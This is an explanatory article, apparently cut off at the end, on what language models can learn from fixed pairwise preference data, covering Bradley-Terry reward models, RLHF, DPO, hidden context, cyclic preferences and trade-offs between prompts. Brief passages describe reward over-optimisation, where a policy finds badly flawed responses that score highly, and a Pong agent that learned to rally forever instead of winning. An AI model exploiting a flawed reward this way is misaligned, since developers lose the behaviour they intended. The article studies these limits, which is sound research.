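# The limits of training AI on fixed pairwise preference comparisons

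## How language models learn from pairwise comparisons

Developers build a large language model in two stages. They first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of documents, after which it can continue almost any document but has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. They then adjust it until it behaves like an assistant. Much of this second stage relies on pairwise comparisons, each of which records which of two responses to a prompt somebody preferred. Most providers still rely heavily on such comparisons, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), though they disclose little about how they use them. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from a fixed set of comparisons, and much of the disagreement is about how training turns those comparisons into changes in the model.

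### One comparison

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a twenty-year-old man writes that he has his first ever date tomorrow. He and the girl will cycle for half an hour to the beach, the weather is too cool for swimming, and he wants tips on what to bring and do. One model's summary mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. Another adds that this is his first date ever, that they are cycling, and that he is nervous.

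A labeller, usually a paid contractor, reads the post and both summaries and picks the better one. Suppose the labeller picks the summary that mentions cycling. Training then uses a triple of the post, the preferred summary and the other summary. The triple doesn't record the labeller's reasons or whether the choice was easy. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 such comparisons.

Labellers can produce comparisons more quickly by ranking several responses at once. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of its GPT-3 model. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. Annotators for a more recent model scored each response on five-point scales and also stated a preference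 between it and an anchor response, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). But models are still usually trained on pairs. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject that almost everyone reduces the data to "chosen" and "rejected" and keeps any ratings separately.

### From labels to scores

A pile of triples does not tell a model how good a new summary is. To get from one to the other, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and it makes the chance of preferring one response depend only on the difference between two scores:

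$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that a person picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. The chance of this is 50% if the two have equal scores, 73% if $y_1$ scores 1 point higher, and 88% if it scores 2 points higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

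The scores come from a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the following loss small on average, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model scores the cycling summary one point above the other, the loss on that comparison is 0.31. If the model puts it one point below, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is nearly three times as strong. In both cases, training raises the cycling summary's score relative to the other's.

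These formulas use only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every possible summary of the beach post changes no predicted probability. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the added amount can vary from prompt to prompt. Comparisons alone therefore cannot establish that a summary of the beach post scoring 3 is better than an answer to a tax question scoring 1. Developers set the overall level of the scores by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shift the scores so that answers written by their labellers have an average score of zero.

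The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that people's choices can be described by a single set of scores, which may not be true. For instance, people may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a pattern that no set of scores can reproduce. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that in such cases the fit converges on the scores whose predicted probabilities come closest to the real ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The fitted scores therefore depend on which pairs somebody chose to compare.

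The standard check on a reward model is its preference accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons that it ranks the same way as the label. Random guessing would score 50%. The InstructGPT reward models scored 72.4% on labellers who had supplied their training data and 69.6% on labellers who had not. These scores are close to the 72.6% rate at which the labellers agreed with each other. A model could exceed that rate, because one that always predicted the majority view would match a random labeller at least as often as two random labellers match each other. At that rate of agreement, the best attainable accuracy would be between 73% and 84%.

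Some newer tests are harder. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model usually has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model tested averaged 84.1% across six areas but scored 66.3% on following precise instructions. Preference accuracy measures how well a reward model predicts labels, not how much it improves the assistant trained with it. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues warn against simply choosing the top scorer, because a reward model from a different family than the model being trained can make the result significantly worse.

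### Three ways to use the comparisons

The classic use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The language model in training, which the literature calls the policy and writes as $\pi$, produces responses; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. The objective has a second term:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

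The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those in the reward model's training data. The second reason matters more here because the reward model is only an estimate fitted to a sample, and a policy that strays far enough can produce bad responses that score highly. This problem is called over-optimisation.

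Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known fact about the objective above: the best policy takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turn that around and the score becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt}$$

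The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores on the same prompt, so the last term cancels. The rest goes directly into the loss, and a developer can train the policy on the triples as if it were a classifier. The policy's own probabilities define an implicit reward, which is high for responses that training has made more likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a score gap of 1 means that the odds between the two summaries have shifted by a factor of about 22,000. Small changes in the probabilities of word fragments can produce a shift this large, because a summary's probability is the product of the probabilities of its several dozen fragments.

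In best-of-N sampling, the developer generates N responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. This requires no further training, but it takes N times as much computation per answer and can only select from what the model already produces.

### Static and on-policy data

Each of these methods can use static comparison data, meaning comparisons collected before training and not added to as the model changes. DPO in its original form uses such data. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, attribute this practice to the cost and delay of human labelling. On-policy data consist of comparisons or scores of responses that the model being trained has just produced. Ouyang and colleagues describe their process as a loop in which new comparisons of the current best policy's responses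 are used to train a new reward model, although most of their comparisons were of responses from earlier models trained only on written examples.

Some training methods combine fixed and fresh data. *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes its prompts from a public preference dataset but does not use its labels. The policy writes new responses, and an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores them. These responses are on-policy, but no person has judged them, and the reward model can apply only what it learned earlier. When interpreting a reported gain from "on-policy" training, it helps to know which parts were fresh.

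Christiano and colleagues encountered the problem with static labels early, while training programs to play video games from people's comparisons of short clips. In one test, they used software instead of a human judge and gave the program only comparisons gathered at the start of training. On the table-tennis game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. They concluded that human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". Collecting new comparisons during training has limits too. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, notes that a policy that rarely produces some good behaviour will rarely generate a comparison that could reward it.

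### The case for comparisons

People train models on comparisons mainly because choosing is easier than scoring. Christiano and colleagues adopted comparisons because they found it much easier for people to compare consistently than to give consistent absolute scores. Shah, Parekh and colleagues had already tested the idea in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), using online workers and seven tasks that ranged from estimating ages in photographs to rating advertising taglines. Some workers gave numbers and others picked the larger of two. Workers who chose which of two pairs of cities lay further apart were wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% when other workers estimated the distances and the researchers compared the numbers. Choosing was faster and less error-prone in all seven tasks, though the error rate was only two percentage points lower for the taglines, the task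 most like judging a chatbot's prose.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked the same experts both to rate and to compare the same Chinese paintings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' rankings agreed at 0.795 when they came from comparisons and 0.697 when they came from ratings. The experts made about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but the gap remained when the researchers equalised the counts. The researchers still needed ratings to put the scores on a common scale, which comparisons could not provide.

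People can also use comparisons to train a model toward goals they can't write down or demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in under an hour.

Despite its limits, training on comparisons has produced measurable improvements. In the Reddit experiments, labellers preferred a small feedback-trained model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation. Labellers also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and when the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should come entirely from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Labellers who had supplied no training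 data favoured InstructGPT about as strongly as those who had.

### Three charges

The critics make three complaints, which are easy to confuse because each problem can lead a model to give the wrong answer. They differ in whether more data of the same kind would help.

One complaint is that the record leaves out context. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but does not reach the model that learns from it, such as who the labeller was or what purpose they had in mind. The labellers for InstructGPT had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the labellers may have misread what the user intended. Someone skimming Reddit may want the shorter beach summary, while a friend about to give advice needs the one with the bicycles. If the triples do not distinguish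 these cases, the reward model learns one ranking for both, based on how often each response beats the others overall (in voting theory, a Borda count). Siththaranjan and colleagues derive this result for an unlimited supply of comparisons, so collecting more labels would make the estimate of the combined ranking more precise but would not separate the two cases.

Another complaint is that a comparison leaves out how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no method which sees only comparisons, however many, can always pick the best available model. The problem arises when a model can only improve on one prompt by getting worse on another. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the strength of a preference from how often people choose each side, but that frequency doesn't measure importance. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious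 spelling mistake and correct medical advice over dangerous advice, so both choices come out near 100% even though the medical one matters far more. Most datasets also have only one label per pair, which isn't enough to show how often people would choose each side.

The remaining complaint is that the comparisons may not cover the tasks a model is later given or the kinds of answer it later produces. More data can help with this in principle. Kim and colleagues study a simplified setting in which the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, which sets aside the other two complaints. In that setting, the error of a model trained on comparisons from a fixed source shrinks slowly as comparisons are added. In the worst case, cutting the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. When each batch comes from the updated policy, the same improvement takes only a fixed number of extra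 rounds. In practice, Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of their data added only about 1.1 percentage points of preference accuracy. How much a model can learn from a fixed source also depends on how often that source produces the responses that matter, because annotators can't label responses it never produces.

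## Proofs about hidden context and cyclic preferences

When no set of scores can match the comparisons, training still gives every response a score, without reporting an error, and those scores rank the responses. Several groups have worked out what that ranking is. They mostly assume unlimited data, so a shortage of labels cannot explain the failures they prove.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

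Siththaranjan and colleagues write a person's utility for a response as $u(a,z)$, where $a$ is the response and $z$ is the hidden context, which can include the labeller's instructions, the day of the week or a momentary lapse of judgement. For a given $z$, the labeller picks the response with the higher utility, or picks one at random if they tie. Averaging over $z$ gives $p(a,b)$, the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$.

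The Borda count of a response is its average share of wins against all $n$ responses, where a response counts as drawing with itself:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training scores $a$ above $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count. The proof is short. At the lowest point of the loss, a tiny change to any one score makes no difference, and this requires that, for every response $a$,

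$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the scores predict for $a$ if it is compared once with each other response. The right side is its actual average number of wins. Adding one half to both sides, for the draw each response has with itself, makes the left side the same increasing function of $r(a)$ for every response. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher score, regardless of how strongly people preferred it in those comparisons.

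The theorem assumes that labellers compare every pair equally often, that labels are unlimited, and that the reward model can give any response any score. Real datasets depart from these assumptions. InstructGPT's labellers compared responses its models had produced, so they saw the models' most common kinds of response most often. When a prompt has only two responses, the Borda count is equivalent to a majority vote. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the reward model has to estimate that vote from similar prompts.

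Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users come from richer families and prefer other content by 1 unit of utility, while the other 20% need the aid information and prefer it by 10. Other content wins 80% of the comparisons, so the fitted gap between the two scores is

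$$\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

in favour of other content. Average utility favours the aid information, by $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$. A chatbot trained on these scores learns to mention the grant less. If the poorer students needed the information a hundred times as badly, the comparisons would come out the same, and so would the scores.

The comparisons alone don't contain enough information to determine which option has the higher average utility. A second population could have the same 80/20 split, but with the poorer students preferring the aid information by only 1 unit. Average utility would then favour other content by 0.6, but the comparisons would be identical to those from the original population. Any method that gives one answer for this dataset is therefore wrong about one of the two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no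 deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited samples of every pair.

They also prove that the learned scores can rank two responses in the wrong order even when, in every pair, most people prefer the response with the higher average utility. This can happen because a response's Borda count also depends on how many people prefer it to responses outside the pair.

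Hidden context can be harmless, though. If it shifts the utility of every response by a random amount drawn independently from the same distribution, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility, under a mild condition. Tired or careless labelling could plausibly have this effect, but family income does not, because it changes the value of grant information far more than that of most other advice.

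Average utility is also a debatable target. The Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile rank among that person's utilities, which mutes extreme preferences. In the college example, this hurts the students who most need help. But Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. The Borda count is a defensible voting rule, but developers who minimise the usual loss end up using it without having chosen it. It also encourages tactical voting, since a labeller can help a favourite by voting against its closest rival.

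The effect appears in HH-RLHF, a widely used Anthropic dataset that combines comparisons by labellers who chose the more helpful and honest response with comparisons by labellers who chose the more harmless one. A reward model trained on the whole dataset gets no information about which criterion a labeller used. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into harmful answers. The helpfulness-only model preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness-only model 3.7% and the combined model 25.1%. The combined model had trained on all the harmlessness labels, so a lack of them doesn't explain why it did worse than the harmlessness-only model. However, the harmlessness-only model agreed with labellers about which response was more helpful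 only 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 68.2% for the combined model. As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a spread of scores instead of a single score.

### When the choice of pairs changes the winner

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the Borda result to DPO without assuming that every pair comes up equally often. DPO's implicit reward then ranks responses by how often they beat a response drawn from the dataset. The order can therefore depend on which responses are in the dataset when people's preferences differ, though not when everyone shares the same preferences.

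In one example, two equally common types of user score three responses. Type A gives them 6, 1 and 4, and type B gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average, at 5. If the first two responses appear equally often in the dataset and the third makes up 2% of it, DPO ranks the second response above the first. If the third response's share rises to 4%, DPO ranks the first above the second, even though the users' scores are the same.

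In another example, users disagree about the length of summaries. One type strongly wants long summaries, another strongly wants short ones, and a third mildly prefers medium ones. With the scores Shirali and colleagues choose, short and long summaries tie for the highest average and medium ones have the lowest, but DPO ranks medium first. Both types with strong views rank medium second, so it wins a slight majority against either alternative.

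Shirali and colleagues also looked for the effect in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated scores for each political group, then ranked the answers by Borda count and by average score. The Borda count put first an answer that was only the second or third choice of each group, while the average score favoured a different one. A moderate change in how often each answer came up for comparison gave the Borda count a new winner. The example shows that real disagreements can have the pattern needed to produce the effect. But it is little evidence of how often chatbot data have that pattern, because the respondents never compared pairs and the researchers picked this question out of many.

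### How much average utility is at stake

So far, the example has assumed that the college students' choices contain no noise. If their choices are noisy, and each student follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, the noise carries some information about how much they care. Richer students, with only 1 unit at stake, would pick other content 73% of the time, and poorer students would almost always pick the grant. Other content would then win 58% of comparisons, and the learned gap would shrink from 1.39 to 0.34 but still wrongly favor other content.

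*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyses how much average utility a training method can lose in the worst case. It defines a method's distortion as the best average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the best possible average, and a distortion of 3 means that users may get a third of it. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, utilities between 0 and 1, and users who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model. It treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't address generalisation between prompts. A user picks $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma\big(s\,(u(a)-u(b))\big)$, where a larger $s$ means that choices follow utility more closely. At $s = 5$, a user picks the better option 99% of the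 time when the utility gap is 1 and 62% of the time when it is 0.1.

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is about 2.5 at $s = 5$. To see why, suppose that just under 20% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and the others at 0.1. The minority almost always votes for the special response, while the majority votes against it only 62% of the time, and the two effects cancel. Every pair splits 50/50. The special response is worth about two and a half times as much on average as any other, but nothing in the comparisons identifies it. A small group's intense preference cannot push its own votes much beyond certainty, so its intensity stops registering.

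RLHF and DPO can do worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues compare them with Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use scores. It aims for a policy that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any rival policy within the permitted distance of the starting model. For large $s$, the worst cases are roughly as follows.

| Method | Policy free to move | Policy held near the starting model |
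|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | at least $s/2$ | at least $s/2$ |
| Nash learning | $s/2$ | $s/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | between $s$ and $s^2/4$ | exponential in $s$, or unbounded |

The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the responses people compared and the responses the model can produce. Suppose that labellers mostly saw comparisons involving a popular response $c$, and rarely compared $a$ with $b$. No single set of scores fits all three pairs, so the fitted scores are less accurate on the rare pair and may rank $b$ above $a$ even if $a$ is far better on average. This error matters when the starting model almost never produces $c$, because the penalty for moving away from that model then prevents the policy from switching to $c$, leaving only the two badly ranked responses. The worst case is unbounded if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

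This mismatch is realistic because static comparison data often come from a different model than the one being trained. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get when the comparisons come from the starting model itself. This gap is significant because a developer can choose to collect comparisons that way.

Nash learning does better because its policy wins at least half the time against any other policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, its average utility can't be too far below the highest. But Nash learning also uses only win rates. In the college example, there are two options and other content wins most comparisons, so Nash learning favours other content, just as RLHF does. Its worst-case guarantee is better, but it won't necessarily give a better answer in a particular case.

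Gölz and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site fits one Bradley–Terry model to votes from people with very different tasks, so the top-ranked model may not be the most useful on average. It also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which breaks the assumption that pairs are drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues have not shown that any ranking on the site is wrong.

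### What comparisons from mixed annotators can reveal

Anonymous comparisons often make it impossible for a developer to identify groups of labellers with different preferences. *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* (2014) gives an example with four responses. In one population, half the people rank them a, b, c, d and the other half b, a, d, c. In another, half rank them b, a, c, d and the other half a, b, d, c. Both populations split evenly between a and b and between c and d, and everyone prefers a and b to c and d. The two populations therefore give the same pairwise results, and they would still give the same results if each person ranked three responses at a time.

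The four-response example shows that rankings of three responses are not always enough to identify different types of annotator, though rankings longer than pairs may be necessary. Raheja and Pochhi's survey, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), states that pairwise comparisons cannot identify these types and that identification requires rankings of three or more responses. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) credits the analysis of pairs against longer rankings to Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis.

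Knowing which labels came from the same person can help more. In the first of those populations, anyone who prefers a to b also prefers c to d, while in the other, they prefer d to c. Two linked comparisons from each person would be enough to distinguish the populations. Similarly, Gölz and colleagues' lower bound no longer covers every possible method once each user supplies two or more comparisons, because a sufficiently elaborate method might exploit patterns within a user's answers. The bound still covers RLHF and Nash learning, which ignore those patterns.

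Shirali and colleagues work out how much such records could help DPO. If each comparison comes with another from the same person, they can correct part of the error in DPO's objective. If every type of user labels every pair, they can construct a loss that finds the policy with the best average reward, but it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that no loss that trains the policy directly can also use the pairs on which the types disagree and still guarantee finding that policy. A developer can avoid the problem by training a separate reward model for each type, but this requires more training and storage.

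A 50/50 split between two responses could come from two groups with opposite tastes, or from people who see no difference but have to pick one. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* examines which of these a given set of forced choices could reflect. A developer would want to serve two opposed groups separately, but leave both responses alone if people see no difference between them.

### When one score is enough

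Pukdee and colleagues start from the comparisons themselves, without assuming that anyone has utilities. For a single score to represent the data exactly, there must be a positive number $h(a)$ for each response such that, for every pair that appears in the data,

$$\frac{p(a,b)}{p(b,a)} = \frac{h(a)}{h(b)}$$

The odds of $a$ beating $b$ must therefore equal the odds of $a$ beating $c$ multiplied by the odds of $c$ beating $b$. Any cycle breaks this condition. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. The odds are 2 to 1 in each comparison, so their product around the cycle is $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$, but the condition requires 1.

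Labellers with different preferences can break the condition without producing a cycle. Suppose that each labeller follows a Bradley–Terry model. Half of them score A 3 points above B and score B and C equally, while the other half score A and B equally and score B 3 points above C. Across the whole group, A beats B 73% of the time, and B beats C equally often. No Bradley–Terry model fits the group, because one that matched both figures would have A beating C 88% of the time, and the true figure is 95%.

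Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that always satisfies the condition. If, for each prompt, one process generates the preferred response and another independently generates the rejected one, then a single score fits perfectly. A developer could do this by labelling a strong model's answers as preferred and a weak model's answers as rejected. The fitted score is then

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

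where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that each process produces the response. This score measures how much more likely the response is to come from the strong model than from the weak one. It may or may not track what people want, so a good Bradley–Terry fit is weak evidence that a reward model has learned people's preferences.

When the condition fails, training finds the closest fit it can, because, as Pukdee and colleagues show, the training loss equals

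$$C + Z\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(a,b)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(a)-r(b))\big)\Big]$$

where $C$ and $Z$ do not depend on the scores, and the rest is the gap between real and predicted chances of a win, averaged over the pairs in the data. The mix of pairs can decide which response wins. In the three-way cycle above, equal numbers of each comparison give all three responses the same score. If the dataset rarely compares A with C, the fit follows the other two pairs and ranks A first. It also predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when two thirds prefer C. Starving a different pair of comparisons would make B or C the winner. The theorem describes the best possible fit with unlimited data, so a real reward model adds its own errors to this one.

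### Replacing the score

One response to cycles is to replace the single number with something richer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each response a list of numbers. In the simplest version each response has two, and the preference for response 1 over response 2 is

$$s = a_1 b_2 - b_1 a_2$$

with the chance of a win equal to $\sigma(s)$. If every response has $b = 1$, this reduces to $a_1 - a_2$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. But the numbers can also place the responses around a circle. Three responses spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 each beat the next about 70% of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. With enough numbers per response, Zhang and colleagues prove, the method can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. It processes each response once, whereas models that read two responses together have to process every pair.

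The method was almost perfectly accurate on a test set of cyclic preferences that its developers built themselves, while a Bradley–Terry reward model did no better than guessing. The method also beat Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

The extra flexibility has a drawback. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a set of responses that form a cycle, plus one response that beats them all. The method cannot represent this with two numbers per response, because a response beats only those within the half-turn ahead of it, and responses that all lie within one half-turn cannot form a cycle. Using more numbers helps, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of them, there is some cycle to which no outright winner can be added. Cycles with an outright winner probably matter in practice, since a clearly correct answer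 can appear with several mediocre ones that people rank inconsistently.

Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary score back in, so that the preference is a difference in scores plus a cyclic term. This improved results on RewardBench 2 by 1.23% with a small Gemma model. Most questions in that benchmark have one right answer and are unlikely to produce cycles, so the modest gain could mean either that cycles are rare in ordinary preference data or that the benchmark seldom contains them.

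Representing a cycle does not settle which response a policy should give. In the three-way example, a policy that always gives response A loses two thirds of its comparisons against one that always gives C. Nash learning instead trains a policy to give each of the three responses equally often, so it wins half its comparisons against any other policy. Game theorists call such a policy a von Neumann winner, and one always exists when there is a single criterion. In principle, training can find one through self-play, in which the policy competes against itself.

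Judging by several criteria at once makes this harder. In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) study training in which a language model judges responses against a checklist for each prompt. They measured how often the judge's preferences were cyclic, using 100 prompts with many responses to each. Cycles were frequent once there were enough responses to compare. Having the judge assess each checklist item separately reduced the cycles but did not eliminate them. Cycles among weak responses do no harm when one good response beats all the others, but often the judge preferred no single response to all the others.

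When responses are compared on several criteria, the mathematics behind self-play no longer applies, because the result depends on whether the policy or its opponent moves first. Zhang, Yu and colleagues look for a policy that does as well as possible on its worst criterion, against an opponent that is penalized for differing from the starting model. The penalty lets them calculate the opponent's best strategy with a formula, so they train only one model. They call the algorithm PROSPER.

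Training with PROSPER raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 42.4 to 49.2 on Arena-Hard and from 37.1 to 55.4 on AlpacaEval, two benchmarks in which an AI judge compares answers. An earlier method that merges the checklist into one weighted score reached 42.5 and 41.4. A version of PROSPER with a fixed opponent scored 47.6 and 51.2, and a version with one overall judgement in place of separate criteria scored 44.2 and 55.3. Separating the criteria therefore seems to have mattered on Arena-Hard but hardly at all on AlpacaEval, and much of the improvement did not depend on an opponent that adapts. PROSPER requires the judge to assess new responses throughout training, so a developer with only a fixed set of comparisons can't use it as it stands.

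### Cycles in language models' own choices

Those judgements came from a language model. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether such cycles are more than random noise, using seven open-weight models. Each model compared every pair within four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in a self-driving-car dilemma called the Moral Machine, US cities by population, and radioactive isotopes by half-life. The researchers repeated every comparison with four versions of the prompt and with the options in both orders.

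Chawla and colleagues use a stricter test than a search for cycles. Suppose a model picks A over B and B over C, each at least half the time. If its choices come from a single set of scores plus ordinary random noise, it should pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B and at least as often as it picks B over C. Every strict cycle fails this test, and so do some sets of choices that contain no cycle. The researchers measured the average size of the failures and compared it with 1,000 simulated datasets in which one ordering and random noise produced all the choices. The real failures were larger than noise could explain in nearly every combination of model and task, and they remained when the prompt and the order of the options were held fixed. The simulations approximate each option's score with its Borda count.

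Some of the failures were cycles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. With prompt and order fixed, the effect typically exceeded noise by between 0.02 percentage points (Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations) and 9 points (OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas).

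Chawla and colleagues suggest that each model contains several consistent orderings and switches between them, much as a group of voters can have cyclic preferences even when each voter is consistent. In most cases, a mixture of orderings predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ordering. They acknowledge that random errors correlated between options could produce similar patterns.

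None of this shows that people behave the same way. The transitivity test covered only models. Chawla and colleagues fit their mixture to human votes on the Moral Machine and found one ordering, with 59% of the weight, that protects children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, that protects doctors and executives. But the votes came from many people, so this result shows that people disagree with one another. Experiments that follow the same person across choices can test whether individuals contradict themselves.

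The factual tasks are also evidence against treating every cycle as a preference that training should preserve. Cities have definite populations, so a model that compared them correctly would never produce a cycle. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest city in the US, third in some of its orderings and forty-first in its main one. If a model like this labels a preference dataset, some of the cycles will be mistakes, and a training method that reproduces every cycle will reproduce those mistakes.

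## Proofs about strength of preference and trade-offs between tasks

Comparisons can mislead a developer even when everyone agrees on them. Whitfill and Slocum describe two models that differ on three prompts. On one, model A gives sound medical advice and model B makes a dangerous error. On the other two, B's answers have slightly better spelling and style. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if the developer values avoiding the medical error at 100 and each of B's improvements at 0.2, A is better by 99.6.

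### Why more labels don't help

Whitfill and Slocum use an example with two prompts to prove that no number of comparisons is always enough to identify the best available model. Suppose model A responds better to one prompt and model B to the other, and two developers disagree about which prompt matters more. They agree about which response to each prompt is better, so they would label every comparison identically. A training method that uses only the labels must give both developers the same model, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

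Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that two different states of the world produce exactly the same data, as the two student populations did in the Pell Grant example. The proof also covers methods that estimate strength of preference from a reward model fitted to the same comparisons.

The missing information is quite specific. Under standard assumptions about rational choice, a developer's preferences between models can be written as a sum over prompts:

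$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Whitfill and Slocum show that replacing $r(x,y)$ with $a\,r(x,y) + b(x)$ leaves these preferences unchanged, as long as $a$ is positive and the same for every prompt. The shift $b(x)$ can differ between prompts, as it can for Bradley–Terry scores. The developer therefore only has to know how an improvement on one prompt compares with an improvement on another. Error-free comparisons don't determine this, because multiplying the medical prompt's scores by a thousand would change none of the labels but could change which model is best.

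None of this matters if one model can give the best response to every prompt. To check whether real training involves trade-offs between prompts, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons had a higher loss than at the start. But some of these increases could come from overfitting or mislabelled pairs, which a better training run might avoid. A higher DPO loss also doesn't always mean that the model writes a worse answer.

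### Queries as voters

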